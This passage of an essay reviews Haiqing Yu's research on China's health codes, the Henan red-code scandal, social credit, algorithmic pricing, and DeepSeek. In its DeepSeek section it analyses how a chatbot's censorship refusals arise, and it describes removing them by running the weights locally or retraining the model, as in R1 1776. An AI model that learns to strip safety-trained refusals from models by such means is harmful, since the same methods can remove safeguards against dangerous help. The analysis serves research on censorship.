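This is good evidence of which functions the apps offered, since anyone can check whether a function exists. It is much weaker evidence of how well those functions worked across China. The twelve codes covered a substantial share of the country's 33 local systems, but Yu used whichever ones her contacts had. The interviews covered two large cities and were not mainly about health codes. She did not sample the posts systematically, and censors had already removed some of them.

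Yu writes that 986 million people, or 99.7 per cent of internet users, had the code by the end of 2020. This also appears to be a mistake, because the official report she cites gives those figures for people who went online by phone.

Liu (2021) also interviewed people about the code for *Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm* and found that errors and breakdowns often disrupted it, which gives Yu some independent support. On public opinion, Yu relies on surveys in which most people supported the code and 98 per cent trusted the national government in 2020. Such answers are hard to interpret in a country where criticising the government can be risky.

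Yu's material ends in February 2022, before the long lockdown of Shanghai that spring. *Red, Yellow, Green*, by Zeuthen and a co-author, reports that by October a district of Shenzhen required people to show a negative test from the previous 24 hours on the health code app before entering shops and restaurants. People may well have felt differently about the code by then.

### The red codes in Henan

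In spring 2022, several rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' deposits. That June, depositors who planned to protest in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, found that their health codes had turned red. Anyone with a red code faced quarantine and could not use public transport, so changing the codes was an effective way to stop a protest.

City investigators later found that officials had ordered red codes for 1,317 depositors, and the authorities punished five officials. Of those depositors, 871 were not in Zhengzhou and had only scanned a Zhengzhou venue code that someone had sent them. Spatial, temporal and relational data cannot explain these red codes, because officials chose the colour and the system only enforced it. A station guard had no reason to ask why a code was red. Cheung and Chen had described the same weakness in blacklists, where each agency acts on another's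 label without checking it.

In *Local Politics in the Age of Automated Decision-Making in China* (2023), Yu and Jesper Willaing Zeuthen, a China scholar at Aalborg University in Denmark, analyse the scandal and how Chinese internet users responded to it. They treat the red codes as a local attempt at "stability maintenance", the authorities' term for preventing and containing protest and unrest, and say the codes became a symbol of officials abusing technology to protect themselves. They call the central government's punishment of local culprits "performative". In their view, the case revealed tension between central and local authorities and the danger of arbitrary systems that do not protect human rights. The online response showed both what public criticism could achieve and its limits.

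"Performative" seems fair if the punishments left the system's weaknesses in place. Disciplining five officials may deter others, but it does not give the next depositor a way to contest a red code before missing a protest. The Sichuan app's complaint button might help with a mistake, but it would be much less useful against officials who had chosen the colour deliberately.

The article with Zeuthen substantially qualifies Yu's earlier emphasis on adaptable authorities but does not reverse it. Her 2022 article had already called fears of misuse legitimate, given the Party-state's record, but its main examples were of officials and companies making concessions after complaints. In Henan, officials used their discretion to assign red codes that kept people from complaining in person, and the central authorities responded only after the codes had had this effect.

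One possible explanation is that authorities give way when they have little to lose. Turning off gate cameras or adding larger type to an app threatens nobody's position, whereas a crowd of angry depositors might. Yu's cases fit this explanation but are too few to establish it. A proper test would need cases where authorities had a lot to lose by giving residents what they asked for, including disputes that never became national scandals.

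## The ADM+S appointment and views on AI, 2020 to 2026

Yu told Digital Asia Hub that her project on social credit let her expand from digital and social media to "the broader field of ADM and society", and that the project fitted the research agenda of ADM+S.

ADM+S studies how automated systems work in practice and how people should design and regulate them. Its researchers work at eight Australian universities, in fields including anthropology, law and computer science. In its 2025 annual report, ADM+S counted 230 members and 20 partner organisations, including Telstra, Google Australia and the Australian Red Cross. Its four research programmes are Data, Machines, Institutions and People, and it concentrates on news and media, mobilities (such as transport and migration), health and social services. Because its mission is to develop "responsible, ethical and inclusive" systems to benefit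 all Australians, a specialist in China was not the most obvious recruit.

### Yu's roles at the centre

Yu was an associate investigator at ADM+S before she became a chief investigator in December 2022. Dela Cruz wrote that she would contribute to the People and Data programmes and help lead the mentoring of research students and early-career researchers. Dela Cruz highlighted Yu's expertise in digital China and in how digital technologies affect society, culture and politics in China, Australia and the Asia-Pacific.

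The two programmes suit her earlier work. The Data programme covers surveillance and social sorting, and the People programme covers how people use and reinvent automated tools, and how inequality shapes them. A study of health codes and the older people who could not show one fits both programmes.

Two months after the announcement, Yu organised a conference called Automated Decision Making and Chinese Societies, held from 1 to 3 February 2023. The plural "societies" was deliberate. In an interview before the event, she said researchers should look beyond the People's Republic to what overseas Chinese do with these technologies in places such as Southeast Asia, and to how people on the periphery influence the "centre". Her WeChat research took the same "global China" approach. The programme included a panel on the health code. Yu said many people believed that governments and industries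 would keep finding new uses for such technologies after the pandemic.

### The book with Rogier Creemers

Yu edited *Automating Governance in China?* (Leiden University Press, 2025) with Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at Leiden University. The book's ten chapters cover subjects including courts, facial recognition, blockchain, social credit and the policing of LGBTQIA+ activists.

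In their introduction, *Automating Governance and Data-Driven Scoring in China*, Yu and Creemers object to studies that explain everything by regime type. They argue that such studies overestimate how centralised and coordinated the system is. The Communist Party has more members than Germany has citizens. Local officials have to turn central directives into something workable, and many national policies begin as local experiments. Knowing that the Party wants to stay in power also does little to predict which systems it will build, since officials disagree about that.

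They say that their own book follows the usual practice of studying Chinese technology as a tool of authoritarian rule, and that no other government is as ambitious about automating its society. They criticise this approach for treating the state and society as opposed and neglecting the disagreements within each, but they don't reject it.

The introduction also explains why automation appeals to the Party. From the 1980s, its leaders combined Marxism with ideas from cybernetics and systems theory, and came to believe that more data and better analysis would produce scientifically optimal policies. Automation also appealed as a way to reduce corruption, by taking decisions away from local officials or exposing them to more scrutiny.

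Yu and Creemers doubt that this happens in practice. Local officials and "grid" workers, who each monitor a small part of a neighbourhood, are often too busy entering data to go out into the streets. Some fake records to meet their targets or deceive their superiors. The red codes in Henan are an even better example, because the automated system gave local officials there a new way to use their discretion.

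All this supports their conclusion that widespread surveillance "does not equal total control", but it doesn't show that the surveillance is mild. One system they cite as dependent on human work is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police database that combines automatically collected information with records that grid workers type in. Human Rights Watch found that police in Xinjiang used it to pick out people for investigation and detention. A system full of errors can still do enormous harm, and a made-up record can get an innocent person into trouble.

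The introduction is also less consistent than its main argument suggests. Yu and Creemers borrow the idea of a "dataist state", which collects data with companies and seeks a monopoly over how people are classified. They call its power "omnipresent in the social body". This is hard to reconcile with officials sending invented data to their superiors, unless the claim is about how widely the state collects data rather than how much it learns.

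On Henan, they go further than Yu and Zeuthen did in 2023, calling the punished officials "scapegoats" of a discriminatory system that the state and its partners designed and promoted. The word understates the responsibility of the people who ordered the red codes, but using it places some of the responsibility on those who built a system that officials could use this way.

### Social sorting and the history of scoring

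The introduction uses David Lyon's concept of social sorting to connect systems that have little technology in common. In social sorting, an organisation uses surveillance data to put people into categories and then treats each category differently. The health code sorted people by colour, and social credit places them on lists.

Yu and Creemers trace the practice back to imperial China, where dynasties registered households to tax them, conscript soldiers and allocate land. The modern version is *hukou*, the household registration system, which divides people into urban and rural residents. Under Mao it strictly controlled where people could live and what resources they received. The government later loosened restrictions on movement, and millions of villagers went to work in cities. Shenzhen now uses a points system to decide which newcomers get residents' rights and public services, and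 presents the calculation as scientific.

This history shows that scoring people predates both AI and Xi Jinping's leadership. It also connects Yu's newest work with her oldest, on Sun Zhigang, whom the police detained over his residence papers.

But a long history of registration does not explain much by itself, since many other states have also counted, taxed and conscripted their people. The differences between the Chinese systems also matter to anyone trying to challenge them. A health code could change colour overnight, so someone with the wrong colour needed a quick way to correct an error. Children traditionally inherited their *hukou* status from a parent, so someone with rural status needs a change in the law.

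Yu and Creemers also mistakenly write that people with low social credit scores go on blacklists, but blacklisting does not depend on scores. Jee's chapter in the same book treats the system as a tool for enforcing the law, which is much closer to how it works.

### Prices that depend on the customer

Yu's own chapter, written with Xuanzi Xu, covers the regulation of algorithmic price discrimination. The Chinese term for the practice is *shashu*, roughly "killing the familiar", because the typical victim is a loyal customer. A platform records what people buy, how often they buy it and what they looked at first. Its software estimates who will tolerate a higher price and charges them more. Customers normally see only their own price, so they may never learn that others were charged less.

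Yu's broad definition of automation can make it hard to tell a failure of automation from an ordinary failure of bureaucracy. This is not a problem with price discrimination, because software sets each customer's price. The case is therefore a good fit for a book on automated decisions.

In most of the book's cases the authorities sort people, but in this case companies do the sorting and the authorities try to limit it. Yu and Creemers write that since 2020 Chinese regulators have put significant obstacles in the way of businesses that make money from personal data. China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, prohibits companies from using automated decisions to charge people unreasonably different prices.

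The word "unreasonable" is hard to apply. A discount for new customers also means that loyal customers pay more, and many people consider it normal. To prove discrimination, a regulator would have to compare the prices different people saw at the same moment and rule out innocent causes such as changing demand or an expired coupon.

Rules of this kind complicate the simple story of an authoritarian state and its obedient technology companies. They may be ordinary consumer protection, but they would also make sense for a government that wants to be the only one sorting its citizens. A useful test of these explanations would be whether officials accept similar limits on their own systems.

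### The DeepSeek essay

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that seemed to match American models at a fraction of the cost, and shares in American technology companies fell sharply. Yu responded in *Open Source and Under Control* (2025), an essay that 360info first published and Impakter republished on 5 February. By then Australia had banned DeepSeek from federal government devices.

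Yu sees a paradox in DeepSeek, which lets others use and modify its model but operates in one of the world's most controlled information environments. She compares the company to the Monkey King of the novel *Journey to the West*, who thinks he has escaped, then finds he is still in the Buddha's palm.

She was enthusiastic about DeepSeek's openness. In her view, DeepSeek showed that clever algorithms could make up for limited computing power, which matters because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Countries with fewer resources could also use its model to build their own. But she thought China's information controls were "an even greater constraint" than limited computing power, and asked whether a model could be "truly world-class" if the state restricted what it could learn and generate.

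Her main evidence was a small test on 29 January 2025. She asked DeepSeek about the Tiananmen Square protests and massacre of 1989, twice in Chinese and once in English. The chatbot refused to answer two of the questions and evaded the other. ChatGPT answered all three thoroughly.

The test shows that DeepSeek's chatbot censored the subject, but not how. There are at least three possibilities:

- The training data may have contained little about the massacre.
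- The developers may have trained the model afterwards to avoid the subject, much as developers train models not to explain how to make a bomb.
- Separate software may have blocked the question or removed the answer, leaving the model itself unchanged.

Yu emphasises the first explanation, writing that DeepSeek is limited to a "walled garden" of approved information while ChatGPT and Llama are trained on uncensored global data. Her test gives that explanation the least support. A model trained on data that never mentioned the massacre would be more likely to give a vague or wrong answer than to refuse, because some part of the system must detect the subject to trigger a refusal.

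A better test is possible because DeepSeek published the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, although not the training data. Anyone with enough computing power can therefore run the model without DeepSeek's app and its filters. If the refusals disappear, the filters caused them; otherwise, the cause is in the model.

Naseh and colleagues investigated this in *R1dacted* (2025), a study of DeepSeek's R1 model. They collected a large set of politically sensitive prompts that R1 refused and other models answered, and found that the censorship persisted when the model ran locally. They thought the likely cause was choices made during training or alignment, the stage at which developers shape a model's behaviour. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity had already released R1 1776, a version retrained to remove the censorship. This suggests that much of the problem was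 learned avoidance, although the retraining could also have supplied missing facts.

Another company can avoid a filter by running the model on its own computers, and can often change a learned refusal with further training. Gaps in the original training data are harder to find, because a model may give a fluent answer that leaves something out.

### How the doubts about Chinese models have held up

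Yu's doubts about capability look much weaker now. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), leading American and Chinese laboratories both regularly set new records for performance or efficiency in 2025. The United States kept its lead. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025* reports that every model at the top of one broad index since 2023 had been American, with Chinese models four to 14 months behind. In late 2026 the best models with downloadable weights were Chinese, but they still trailed the best American models by some months.

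A few months' delay is hard to reconcile with the idea that censorship is a greater obstacle than computing power. Most capability tests cover subjects like mathematics and programming, which don't require a model to know about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. The results therefore provide little evidence about Yu's other worry, that people cannot rely on these models for politics and history.

Her prediction that other countries would build on Chinese models has held up well. The Decoder reports that Singapore's national AI programme is building its main model on Qwen, from China's Alibaba, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek as part of its cloud services in Africa. Singapore has ample resources, but the mechanism is the one Yu described. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* also describes Chinese models spreading worldwide because developers are free to use and customise them.

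This spread makes the source of the censorship more important. On WeChat, Tencent can delete an Australian outlet's article at any time. A Chinese laboratory cannot change a model that someone has already downloaded, but any avoidance it trained into the weights will remain in that copy. People who use the finished product may not know which model it runs on.

### Languages, imagination and AI safety

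Yu's main current project at ADM+S is on the related question of whose languages and cultures automated systems recognise. She leads the project, Language and Cultural Diversity in ADM, with Heather Horst of Western Sydney University. According to ADM+S's *Language and Cultural Diversity in ADM*, the Asia-Pacific has 60 per cent of the world's population and more than 3,000 languages. Yu and Horst are studying who is left out when automated systems become part of daily life there, and what their exclusion can teach us about digital inclusion. The project covers migrant and First Nations communities in Australia as well as people elsewhere in the region.

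Digital Asia Hub and Telstra are partners, and the Leiden Asia Centre is a collaborator. The centre also lists Yu and its academic director, Florian Schneider, as editors of its Voices of Asia project.

By December 2025, the team had held events in Tokyo, Hong Kong, Melbourne and Bohol in the Philippines, worked on reports about automated decisions and about AI for development in Asia, and published a special issue of the journal *Asiascape: Digital Asia*. Schneider and Yu (2025) introduce the issue's ten contributions in *AI Imaginaries in Asia*. An "imaginary" is something a group imagines together, such as a future with AI. Schneider and Yu argue that ideas from Silicon Valley and Hollywood dominate these imaginaries, and that Asian societies have other ways to think about technology. They want policymakers to consider local stories, expectations and values, especially when trying to help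 the people who need it most.

Research of this kind can show why people welcome or distrust a system, but not whether the system processes Tagalog incorrectly or rejects more applications from people who write in Vietnamese. To find out who is left out, the team will need to examine particular systems and the people they affect. It planned fieldwork in Sydney, Perth and the wider region for 2026.

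None of this is AI safety research in the usual sense. Yu mentions "superintelligent AI" near the end of her DeepSeek essay, but only to ask what kind of intelligence we need and "who gets to decide". She does not discuss how to make powerful systems reliably do what their developers intend, which is the alignment problem safety researchers care about most. Her question still matters for that work, because developers can use the same training methods to stop a model from helping with a weapon or from discussing a massacre, and someone has to choose what the model refuses.

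Schneider and Yu address the technical field more directly when they complain that AI innovations avoid "any interest in the inner workings" of neural networks. This is wrong as a general claim, because interpretability researchers at companies and universities study those inner workings, often for safety reasons.

In 2026, Yu hosted a roundtable with 15 visiting students from Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to ADM+S (2026). She said it covered AI imaginaries, the effects of AI on work, and collaborative research. The centre's plans for the year included two reports from Yu and her colleagues on large language models in Asia, one about the technical infrastructure behind open-source models and the other about policies and public debate. The second would be a natural place to compare what governments in the region mean by "safe" AI, which in China can include political control of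 a model's output.
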